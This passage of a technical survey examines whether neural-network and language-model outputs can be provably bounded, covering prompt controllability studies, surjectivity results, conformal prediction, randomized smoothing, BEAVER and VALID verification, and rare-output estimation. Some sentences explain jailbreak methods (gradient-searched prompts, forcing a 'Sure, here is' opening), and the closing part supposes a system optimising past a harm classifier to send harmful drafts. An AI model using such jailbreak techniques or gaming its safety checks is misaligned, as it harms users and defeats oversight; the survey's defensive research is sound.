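where each example pairs a text $x_0$ with a target $y$, and $R^k$ allows only prompts of up to $k$ tokens. In other words, short prompts fail to reach the target in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases.

The main experiment used 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles, with the token that actually came next as the target. For each passage, a program searched for a prompt that, when placed before the passage, would make the model output the target under greedy decoding. It tried prompts of one token, then two, and so on up to ten. The experiment was run on Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, and repeated with harder targets.

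| Target token | Reached with a prompt of up to 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| The real next token | over 97% (all three models) |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | at least 85% (all three models) |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% (Falcon-7B) |

In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. When targets were drawn from the whole ranking, the unlikely ones that the program reached did not need noticeably longer prompts than the likely ones. An output's low probability in ordinary use is therefore weak protection against someone who can choose the prompt.

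All these percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. Showing that an output is unreachable requires a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues give one for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that mixes information between tokens. The fixed text pushes the layer's output partly in a direction away from the target, and the prompt has to cancel that push. A prompt of $k$ tokens can cancel at most $k\gamma$, where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the size of the prompt's token vectors. If the push is larger than $k\gamma$, no prompt of that length can reach the target. The theorem covers the numerical output of one layer, not the text a whole model writes, and it rules out fewer outputs as prompts get longer.

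Control-theoretic work on language models has since grown. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and describes three ways to steer a model: optimising its input, editing its parameters and intervening on its activations. The 2023 experiments left open whether a user can steer whole replies over several turns.

### How GenCtrl samples a dialogue

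In January 2026, a team mostly from Apple published a method for measuring this. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, don't search for clever prompts. They send a model many ordinary requests and record which outputs come back, so the method works on any text or image generator without access to its internals:

1. Choose a source of starting texts, a template for the requests and a readout.
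2. Divide the possible measurements into $N$ bins. A formality score between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1, gives ten.
3. From one starting text, run $m$ dialogues with randomly drawn requests and record which bins the replies fall into.
4. Repeat this for $k$ starting texts and keep only the bins that the model reached from all of them.

The required number of dialogues follows from a short argument. If a bin has a probability of at least $p$ of turning up in each dialogue, the chance that $m$ independent dialogues all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ such bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$, and noting that $m$ dialogues cannot fill more than $m$ bins, gives

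$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

For ten bins and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the formula gives these numbers:

| Rarest output that the test must find ($p$) | Dialogues needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 104 |
| 1 in 100 | 528 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,296 |
| 1 in a billion | 5.3 billion |

With a single bin, this is essentially the rule of three from reliability testing. Cheng and colleagues checked the first row on a real model. They used 10,000 replies to estimate the true reachable set, then ran the procedure 200 times. With 104 samples it met the 95% guarantee, and about 40 would have been enough. One worked example in the paper gives 2,204 samples where the formula gives 5,073, apparently because the example mixes two logarithm bases.

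The method does not cover outputs rarer than $p$. A fatal command that appears once in 10,000 dialogues has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 528. The guarantee also holds only for the chosen starting texts, requests and readout, so a new request template needs a new test.

A second formula sets the number of starting texts. To find the outputs that are reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of them, the test needs

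$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the error from outputs that survive by luck and $\delta_C$ is the chance of exceeding that limit. With the paper's settings ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $p = 0.05$ and 95% confidence overall) and ten bins, this comes to about 60 starting texts and 200 dialogues from each, or roughly 12,000 dialogues.

The fourth step is stricter than the definition it is meant to estimate. An output reachable from 90% of starting texts should count, but if the other 10% can't produce it at all, there is only a 0.2% chance ($0.9^{60}$) that it will be reachable from all 60 sampled texts. The paper describes its estimate as containing every output that qualifies, which seems wrong. A low score can therefore mean that outputs are unreachable from only a few starting texts.

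### What the models could and could not do

The main experiments used three small open-weight language models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. A fourth model wrote the conversation openings used as starting texts. In one task, software prompted the model for a story with a given formality, such as 25.65%, and scored the reply with a neural classifier. If the score was off, the next message gave the target, the score and whether the reply was too formal or too informal. Each dialogue lasted up to five turns.

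Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models could reach every level of formality, and all of them tended to produce formal text. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma reached every level by the fifth turn. The table shows the share of the requested range that each model could reach in four tasks, with five examples and five turns.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
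| Formality from 0 to 1 | partial | 100% | 100% |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | partial | 100% | partial |

A model's score on one task is a poor predictor of its score on another. Qwen reached every level of formality but only 7% of the word lengths, because it often produced stock sentences such as the quick brown fox one. Gemma could not reliably produce both even and odd numbers from enough starting texts. SmolLM3 usually produced the right kind of number but failed the test because some starting texts caused errors. These results underlie the paper's conclusion that controllability is "surprisingly fragile".

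For Qwen and Gemma, five examples in the first message helped more than five turns of correction without examples, while for SmolLM3 the correction helped more. The models also tended to overshoot. In one dialogue, Qwen's target was 96.31% formality, and its first four replies scored between 99.62% and 99.72%. Each time the software told it that the reply was too formal, Qwen changed a word or two, and its fifth reply repeated its second. The dialogue still counts as a success because the test accepts errors of up to 10 percentage points.

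A request for "25.65% formal" text may be meaningless without an explanation of the classifier's scale. This may be why examples helped so much, but it can't explain the failures with even numbers and word lengths, where the request has an exact meaning. The team had also manually checked that texts with the requested formality scores existed. "Uncontrollable" here means that the chosen requests did not produce the output, though a better prompt might.

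Larger models did better. In the Qwen family, the share of formality levels that a model could produce rose steadily from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, though accuracy improved much less after about 4 billion. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. The team tested no larger language models, so the results are weak evidence about the biggest systems now in use. Replies matched the request less closely with random sampling than with greedy decoding, but the overall pattern was the same.

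A model that can produce every output may still not produce the one requested. The image generators FLUX-s and SDXL each produced the full range of colour saturations, but the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation produced was below 0.1. If the generator is deterministic, an engineer could still control it with a lookup table showing, for example, that requesting 70% produces 30%, but an ordinary user without the table could not. FLUX-s did better at counting. For requests of 0 to 20 objects, the number it produced was closely correlated with the number requested, though it was off by a median of 3.5.

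There is no general answer to whether generative models are controllable, even in the control theorist's sense, because the same model can be controllable on one task but not another, and a different prompt can reverse the result. This is evidence against the blanket claim that language models cannot be steered, and equally against assuming that a particular model can be. It does not settle LeCun's claim, which is about excluding wrong outputs.

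### Steering and exclusion

Let $B$ be the set of forbidden outputs. A model is steerable if, for every starting text and every wanted output, *some* input produces that output. It is safe if, for every starting text, *no* input produces an output in $B$:

$$R_t(x_0) \cap B = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } x_0.$$

A model with a perfect controllability score therefore fails on safety, and anyone who can type freely may be able to exploit it. A pump model that never orders a high dose for a patient with low glucose scores lower than one that can be prompted to order one, but it is the better model to connect to a pump.

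The two properties also need different evidence. One successful prompt is enough to prove that an output is reachable, but after any number of failed prompts, another might still work. Bhargava and colleagues found many of their prompts with greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that other researchers had developed to make "jailbreak" prompts, which get models to produce text they were trained to refuse. Engineers looking for reliable prompts can therefore use the same algorithm as attackers looking for harmful ones.

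GenCtrl samples requests from a fixed template, so it does not imitate an attacker, who would pick the worst request available. Cheng and colleagues suggest estimating reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a future use. They also suggest sorting outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe, when finer divisions would need too many samples. This barely helps with rare failures, since a $p$ of one in a billion still requires 3.7 billion dialogues.

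### An input for almost every output

Can training remove the dangerous outputs from the reachable set? Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, argue that in principle it can't, at least for the building blocks of modern transformers. A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. A typical transformer layer computes

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

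where $\mathrm{LN}$, layer normalisation, rescales its input to a limited size. The second term therefore never exceeds some fixed size $M$. If $x$ were a single number, then as it rose from far below zero to far above, $g(x)$ would do the same without jumping, so it would pass through every value on the way. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to lists of numbers. It holds for any continuous $f$, whatever the training did to the weights, and stacking such layers preserves it.

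In one demonstration, researchers found an input that made GPT-2, a 2019 model, output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025. The model can't have memorised the sentence, so the result shows only that the input could force that output.

The theorem is much weaker when applied to chatbots. It assumes that an attacker can set the model's internal vectors to any values, but typed text can produce only some of them. It also fails once the model has to read its own output. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that with as few as two generated steps, no input can produce certain pairs of outputs. Even when a suitable input exists, an attacker may not be able to find it. The attacker must also know the desired text in advance, although forcing a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" often leads a model to supply the rest.

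They consider robots a more serious case, since an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause harm. For one common design of robot controller, they prove that almost any sequence of actions can be triggered by some sequence of observations. This proof also lets the observations take any values, but a real camera produces pixels within a fixed range, so there may be no scene that could produce the observations needed to trigger a harmful movement. To rule out such a movement for a given robot, an engineer would need a verifier that covers the camera's actual range.

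Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence, and contrast it with filters that act on the output. The pump's clamp and the decoder's mask also act on the output, so their hard bounds hold even if the network can produce anything. A designer can therefore make forbidden outputs impossible even if inputs can still steer the model among the permitted ones.

Another option is to restrict the inputs. If nurses choose from 20 fixed requests and the software describes each patient with one of 50 standard texts, the model can receive only 1,000 different prompts. With greedy decoding and a fixed order of arithmetic, an engineer can run all 1,000 and read the results. This gives a hard bound on the outputs without any proof about the network, but nurses can't ask for anything else.

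## Can the probability of a bad output be bounded tightly enough?

An engineer can read every output of a model that accepts only 1,000 prompts, but most useful networks accept far too many inputs for that, and many are too large for a verifier. The alternative is to bound the probability of a bad output. Counting failures in tests can't show that a network meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Several methods get further by using extra information, such as the distribution of the inputs or the probabilities that a language model computes, but each result depends on the quality of that information.

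### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen average frequency. For an insulin pump, it works like this:

1. Engineers collect $n$ cases that the network did not train on and for which they know the right flow $r$.
2. They score each case by the size of the network's error, $|f(x) - r|$.
3. They sort the scores and take the $k$th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the error rate they will accept.
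4. For a new patient, the software reports every flow within that distance of $f(x)$.

With 999 cases and an error rate of 1%, $k$ is $1{,}000 \times 0.99 = 990$. If the 990th smallest error is 0.4 units an hour, the software reports $f(x) \pm 0.4$.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The error therefore has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest, in which case the reported range contains the right flow. This proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds even for an untrained one, although the range would then be very wide.

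The error rate $\alpha$ cannot usefully be set below $1/(n+1)$. For a smaller $\alpha$, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only set with the guarantee is the one that contains every possible flow. With 999 cases, the limit is therefore one miss in 1,000. A rate of one in a billion requires 999,999,999 cases, which would take 114,000 years to collect from a single pump recording one case an hour.

The rule of three would require three times as many cases. Conformal prediction needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. With 999 calibration cases and a target miss rate of 1%, the true miss rate for any one calibration set will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

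A low average miss rate can also hide a high rate in one group of patients. If 5% of the patients are children, a pump that misses for 20% of children and no adults still has a 1% miss rate. Engineers can calibrate separately for children, but they then need enough cases from children alone. The guarantee also stops holding when the patient population changes. Weighted versions of the method can correct for a distribution shift if engineers know its form, while adaptive versions widen the sets only after misses occur. At a 1% miss rate, a pump that runs hourly would miss about 88 times a year, with no limit on how large each miss could be.

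### Randomized smoothing

Calibration cases are expensive because they come from real patients. Randomized smoothing uses noise that the engineers generate themselves. In the standard version, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, the software makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. Suppose that label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no change to the picture smaller than

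$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the most common label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The reason is that a small change to the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the shifted cloud still overlaps heavily with the old one.

If $p$ is 99% and $\sigma$ is 0.25, $R$ is about 0.58. This limits the combined size of the changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, one colour value could change by more than half its range, or every value could change by about 0.4 parts in 255.

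The method works on networks of any size, because the engineers only need to run them. But the engineers have to estimate $p$ from samples, so each certificate has some chance $\alpha$ of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and an $\alpha$ of one in 1,000. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the engineers can claim that $p \ge \alpha^{1/n}$. Cutting $\alpha$ to one in a billion while keeping the same bound therefore takes only three times as many copies.

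With smoothing, a one-in-a-billion chance that the certificate is wrong is easy to achieve because the engineers know the distribution of the noise exactly. The chance that the network misses a pedestrian can be higher, because a smoothed network can consistently give the wrong label and the certificate covers only changes to the input smaller than $R$.

### Random inputs with a known distribution

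If engineers know the distribution of a network's inputs, they can sometimes calculate the distribution of its outputs. The TU Wien method that divides a small network's input space into simple regions does this. For example, the output of the two-neuron network that computes the absolute value of $x$ is a straight line on each side of zero. If $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, it has a 5% chance of being above 0.9 and a 5% chance of being below −0.9, so the output exceeds 0.9 with a probability of exactly 10%.

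*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) extends this to networks with curved activation functions. The method builds two ReLU networks, one whose output is always above the original's and one whose output is always below it. If the lower one exceeds a limit 9.9% of the time and the upper one 10.1%, the original exceeds it between 9.9% and 10.1% of the time. The method also bounds the input distribution above and below with simpler functions, and the paper proves that the resulting bounds converge to the true values as the pieces of these approximations get smaller.

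The method was tested on small networks for three standard datasets (diabetes, irises and wines), with one to three random inputs. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076. Estimates from 100 million random samples often fell outside the bounds, especially where the distribution was nearly flat, so the proven bounds could be more precise than a very large simulation.

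Even the smallest average gap is 80,000 times as large as one in a billion. Using smaller pieces would reduce it, but the computation needed grows steeply with the number of inputs. The proof also requires that the inputs stay within fixed limits and that their exact distribution is known, which is a harder problem. If sensor errors follow a bell curve, about one in 500 million readings is off by more than six standard deviations. If engineers know only the mean and standard deviation of the errors, the proportion could be as high as one in 36.

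### Random inputs with a known mean and spread

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) assumes that only the mean and covariance of the inputs are known. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Worst-case CVaR is the highest value of this average over all distributions with that mean and covariance. Let a positive loss mean the output has broken a rule. If the worst-case CVaR is zero or less, the output breaks the rule with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the average loss in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases is still zero or less.

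Kishida replaces each neuron with quadratic inequalities that it always satisfies, which turns bounding the probability of a bad output into a convex optimisation problem. The demonstrations include a control loop with two state variables. The size of the problem grows with the number of neurons, or in some versions with the square of that number.

Protection against every distribution requires a large margin at small probabilities. For the simplest kind of loss, a weighted sum of the inputs, the worst-case CVaR is the mean plus $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations. The table compares this margin with the one a normal distribution would require.

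| Tail level $\varepsilon$ | Margin for any distribution | Margin for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.95 standard deviations | 2.67 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 4.95 |
| 1 in a billion | 31,623 | 6.16 |

If the pump's flow has a standard deviation of 0.1 units an hour, the margin is about 1 unit at the 1% level and 3,162 units at the one-in-a-billion level, while the pump's full range is only 5. These margins can't be reduced without more information, because some distributions with the same mean and standard deviation come arbitrarily close to them. A one-in-a-billion claim therefore also requires an assumption about the shape of the tail or a known physical limit on the quantity. Kishida recommends taking the size of the dataset into account when choosing $\varepsilon$, since the mean and covariance are estimates.

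### A collision-avoidance controller

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability of a near mid-air collision over a whole encounter between two aircraft. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The neural networks in the paper advise a pilot once a second to climb, descend or carry on. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

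The researchers divided the possible states into cells, and a verifier listed every piece of advice that the network could give somewhere in each cell. They then worked backwards from the collision cells, which have a probability of 1, using

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} P(c').$$

Here $A_c$ is the list of possible advice in cell $c$, $p_i$ is the probability that the aircraft respond in the $i$th way, and $C_i$ contains the cells they could then reach. The two maxima take the worst case over the possible advice and over the reachable cells. If the aircraft have a 70% chance of moving to a region whose cells have bounds of 0.03 and 0.13, and a 30% chance of moving to a safe cell, the new bound is $0.7 \times 0.13 = 0.091$.

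The bound is too loose to be useful when the cells are large. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 1.0, which every probability satisfies. Dividing the critical cells further lowered the bound to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and 0.0268 with 12 million. Analyzing the full model took ten days on nine processor cores. The analysis proved that the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft would cross paths, and below 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight.

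A bound of 6% per encounter could meet a target of one failure in a billion hours only if such encounters happened less than once in 60 million hours. More computing would probably not lower the bound much. For level flight, the proved bound was only slightly above what simulations and the original lookup table gave, so most of the risk comes from the model. That model assumes, for example, that aircraft accelerate against the advice 20% of the time. Katz and colleagues call it conservative. Assuming more obedient pilots would lower the bound, but someone would then have to show that pilots are that obedient.

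### Rule-breaking replies from a language model

A language model computes the probability of every token it might write, so engineers can add up probabilities instead of drawing samples. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this for a single prompt and a rule that no later text can repair once a reply has broken it. Suppose the rule is that a pump model must never order more than 2 units. The verifier runs the model on the prompt, then on the most probable unfinished reply, and so on:

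| Text so far | What the model's probabilities show | Chance of obeying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Hold" 70%, "Give" 30% | 0% to 100% |
| "Hold" | The reply ends here 95% of the time | 66.5% to 100% |
| "Give" | The next digit is 5 in 10% of cases and 1 in the rest | 66.5% to 97% |

The lower bound on the probability that a reply obeys the rule is the total probability of the finished replies that obey it. The upper bound is one minus the total probability of text that has already broken it. Both bounds hold whenever the engineer stops. Suresh and colleagues prove that starting with the most probable text reaches a given tolerance in the fewest runs of the model.

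In the first version of the work, from December 2025, models were tested on writing formulas to solve arithmetic problems. After an average of 25 runs per problem, BEAVER showed that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 would answer correctly between 34.3% and 35.6% of the time. Adding up the probabilities of randomly sampled replies gave a wider range, 34.1% to 43.3%.

A revised version tests five open-weight models on prompts designed to draw out private email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. Each reply has at most 16 tokens in the email task and 32 in the other two. The table shows the toxicity results for 300 prompts per model. The last three columns count the prompts for which the chance of a toxic reply was proved to be over 10%, proved to be at most 10%, or not proved either way.

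| Model | Average bounds on a non-toxic reply | Over 10% | At most 10% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4% to 90.8% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% to 31.7% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4% to 39.4% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.6% to 78.6% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.2% to 23.7% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

These proofs cover models with up to 70 billion parameters and took about two minutes per prompt, but their bounds are very far from one in a billion. BEAVER stopped when every unfinished reply had a probability of at most 0.1%, but 200 replies at 0.1% each add up to 20%. If the cutoff were one in a billion, there could be up to a billion unfinished texts of each length, which would mean up to 32 billion model runs for a 32-token reply. The replies left unfinished could still add up to more than one in a billion.

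The method is therefore better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. It needs access to the model's probabilities, and its results apply only to the tested prompt, at temperature 1 and up to the length limit. To cover a range of prompts, Suresh and colleagues test 300 drawn at random and estimate how common risky prompts are in the whole range. They show, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of their adversarial prompts about email addresses give every model a more than 10% chance of revealing a leaked address. Even if all 300 prompts had passed, up to 1% of the range could still have been risky.

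A developer who controls the decoder can often do better by masking the tokens that would break the rule, which reduces the probability of a violation to zero. Suresh and colleagues think verification matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can then force users to keep a safeguard on.

### Off-topic answers, for every prompt

Jailbreaks are a problem for BEAVER because attackers write new prompts. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a bound that holds for every prompt. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model $L$ proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$, and the software accepts it only if

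$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\,G(y),$$

where $G(y)$ is the guide's probability for the answer and $k$ sets how strict the test is. After $T$ rejected attempts, the system refuses to answer. The probability that it gives the answer $y$ is then at most $T\,2^{kN}G(y)$. The guide never reads the prompt, so an attacker can't raise this limit by rewording the request.

Suppose that $2^k$ is 20, the system makes one attempt and the answer has 20 tokens. If the guide gives an off-topic answer an average probability of 0.001 per token, the limit is $(20 \times 0.001)^{20}$, or about $10^{-34}$. For a medical answer that the guide gives an average of 0.04 per token, the limit is about 1%, which restricts useful replies much less.

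Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer-science news and medical questions. With settings that wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic text, 95% of the off-topic test answers had limits below $10^{-10}$. For the medical system, they could bring the limit for every off-topic test answer below $10^{-5}$ by accepting 15% false rejections. The system's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with the limit at $10^{-5}$, and to 47.7% at $10^{-10}$.

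A limit of $10^{-10}$, which is stricter than one in a billion, applies to only one exact wording. If a harmful answer has 30 places where either of two synonyms would work, it has about a billion versions, and limits of $10^{-10}$ on each add up to about 11%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits for all off-topic answers is intractable, but they suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. That calculation covers one particular answer. For a list of 1,000, the total probability could be 1,000 times higher.

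The proof also requires the system to draw its answers at random with the probabilities used in the test. Greedy decoding would remove the guarantee, because the chosen answer then has a probability of 1, whatever the ordinary scores are.

Staying on topic is a weak form of safety in any case. The guide can't detect whether an answer fits the question, and Emde and colleagues expect it to confuse similar sentences that have opposite meanings.

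### Estimating rare outputs

Other researchers try to estimate very small probabilities without proving an upper bound. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem of estimating how often small transformers give a particular token the highest score on a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when this is too rare to show up in random samples.

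One approach is importance sampling, which looks for inputs that trigger the output, samples them more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for the difference. If $D$ is the real distribution of inputs and $Q$ is the one used for sampling, the estimate is the average of

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{bad output}] \times \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose one input in a billion contains a phrase that triggers the bad output. A sampler that includes the phrase half the time sees about 500 failures in 1,000 runs. Each failure has a weight of $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the average over the 1,000 runs is about $10^{-9}$, the correct probability. But if a second, more common phrase also triggers the output and the search never finds it, the estimate will be too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the error.

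The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. One version splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines each of those parts with every remainder, so a thousand real activations give a million artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent, which is often untrue in language models. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

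*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) disputes how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no trigger and returns zero, which makes the original score infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

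Parulekar and Liu use a score that stays finite at zero and propose an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, discards those below a cutoff for how much they favour the target token, copies the survivors and moves the copies at random while keeping them above the cutoff. It then raises the cutoff and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. If half survive each time, the estimate after 30 stages is $0.5^{30}$, or about one in a billion.

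They tested this on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. When errors in both directions counted about equally, the new method did better than extrapolation on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. That bias is useful for a safety audit, but an estimator that usually overestimates still doesn't provide an upper bound. The new method also has a weakness, which is that it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations instead of the true one.

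For larger models, Erik Jones and colleagues use a small sample of prompts to forecast failures across many more in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure the probability that each prompt leads to a given bad behaviour, and find that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of prompts. For example, if the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts, the trend suggests one in 1,000 among 100,000 prompts. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Developers can use such a trend as an early warning, but it may miss a different kind of failure, such as one triggered only by a secret phrase.

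### Set against one in a billion

| Method | What the probability refers to | Level reached | Type of result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction, 999 cases | The set misses the right answer | 1 in 1,000 | Proof, on average | New cases resemble the old ones |
| Randomized smoothing | The certificate is wrong | 1 in 1,000, and cheap to reduce | Proof, with a chance of error | Changes are smaller than $R$ |
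| Kofnov and colleagues | An output exceeds a limit | Average gap of 0.00008 at best | Proof | Exact input distribution |
| Kishida | An output breaks a rule | Any, with margins that soon become useless | Proof | Exact mean and covariance |
| Katz and colleagues | Near collision in one encounter | 6% | Proof | Model of pilots and aircraft |
| Suresh and colleagues | A reply to one prompt breaks a rule | 10% threshold | Proof | The checking program is right |
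| Emde and colleagues | One exact off-topic answer | Below $10^{-10}$ | Proof | Few harmful wordings |
| Parulekar and Liu | A chosen token comes first | About $10^{-9}$ | Estimate | Fitted activations match real ones |

Only the last two rows reach one in a billion, and neither proves that a whole class of dangerous outputs is that rare.

Tighter calculations have limited value because the assumptions behind them can be wrong. Suppose engineers prove a failure rate of $10^{-12}$ an hour for patients like those in their data, and are 99.9% sure that future patients will be similar. If the rate for different patients would be $10^{-5}$, the overall rate is about $0.001 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-8}$, ten times the aviation limit. Proving a rate a thousand times lower for similar patients would barely change this figure. To claim an overall rate of $10^{-9}$, the engineers would need to be 99.99%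 sure of their assumption, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify that.

Developers can be much surer of things they control, such as the noise they add to a picture or the tokens they mask. For a strict target, it therefore makes sense to rule out as many failures as possible by design and use probabilities only for the rest. With a looser target, such as one miss in 100, a clinic could calibrate a screening tool with as few as 99 recent cases and repeat the calibration whenever its patients change.

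## Does a bounded output make a safe system?

A mask can set the probability of a forbidden output to zero, and a verifier can prove that a small network never breaks a rule. Either method prevents harm only if its rule describes that harm. An engineer can write a suitable rule for a car's steering, but nobody has written one for medical advice. Much of the dispute over guarantees is about whether the uses that matter are more like steering or more like medical advice.

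### A steering angle and a piece of advice

A steering angle is a number with a range, and its effects follow known physics. If a car travels at speed $v$, has its axles a distance $L$ apart and turns its front wheels by an angle $\delta$, its sideways acceleration is about $v^2\tan\delta/L$. If the tyres slide above an acceleration $a$, the car avoids a skid as long as

$$|\tan\delta| \le \frac{aL}{v^2}.$$

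With axles 2.7 m apart and tyres that hold up to 4 m/s², the limits are:

| Speed | Largest safe angle |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.2° |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.5° |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.7° |

A few lines of code can enforce this rule whatever the network outputs. Similar rules can keep the car in its lane and, like the braking filter, away from obstacles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers can define safety for the whole car even when they can't define correct object detection. But the rules still rely on measurements. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) mentions a specification for an unmanned aircraft that refers to the distance to an intruder but doesn't allow for errors in measuring it.

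The rule "Do not give harmful medical advice" can't be written as a formula that bounds the output, because the same text can be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. "Take ibuprofen for the pain" is ordinary advice for most adults but can injure someone with kidney disease. The harm also depends on whether the reader follows the advice and what they would have done without it. Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot with this rule as an example of a system whose safety is hard to specify. They say that a robust definition of harm would need a very detailed model of the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only the advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

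Designers can write partial rules, such as "Never recommend more than the maximum dose in the national drug guide", and software can check them if the drug and dose appear in fixed fields. Where no such rule can be checked, a proof needs a measurable substitute for harm, often a classifier trained on experts' labels. The proof then covers only the classifier's score, as with the barrier against toxic text.

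Better training can't remove all of a classifier's errors. Bensalem and colleagues divide them into errors from imperfect training, errors from the limits of the network's design, and the Bayes error, which remains when a case has no single right label. Suppose doctors all agree on 90% of answers, and 80% of doctors would call each remaining answer safe while 20% would call it harmful. Even the best possible classifier would then disagree with a randomly chosen doctor 2% of the time.

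A stand-in can also fail because a system optimises against it. Suppose 1% of a model's drafts are harmful and the classifier misses 1% of those, so one draft in 10,000 is harmful but passes. If the system sends the first draft that passes, patients rarely see a harmful one. Now suppose the system writes 10,000 drafts for each question and sends the passing draft that patients would like most, and that patients prefer the harmful ones because they promise a quick cure. If the drafts are independent, at least one harmful draft will pass for 63% of questions, and the system will send one, even though the classifier is as accurate as before. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this effect as Goodhart's law, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is good at optimising.

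### World model, specification and verifier

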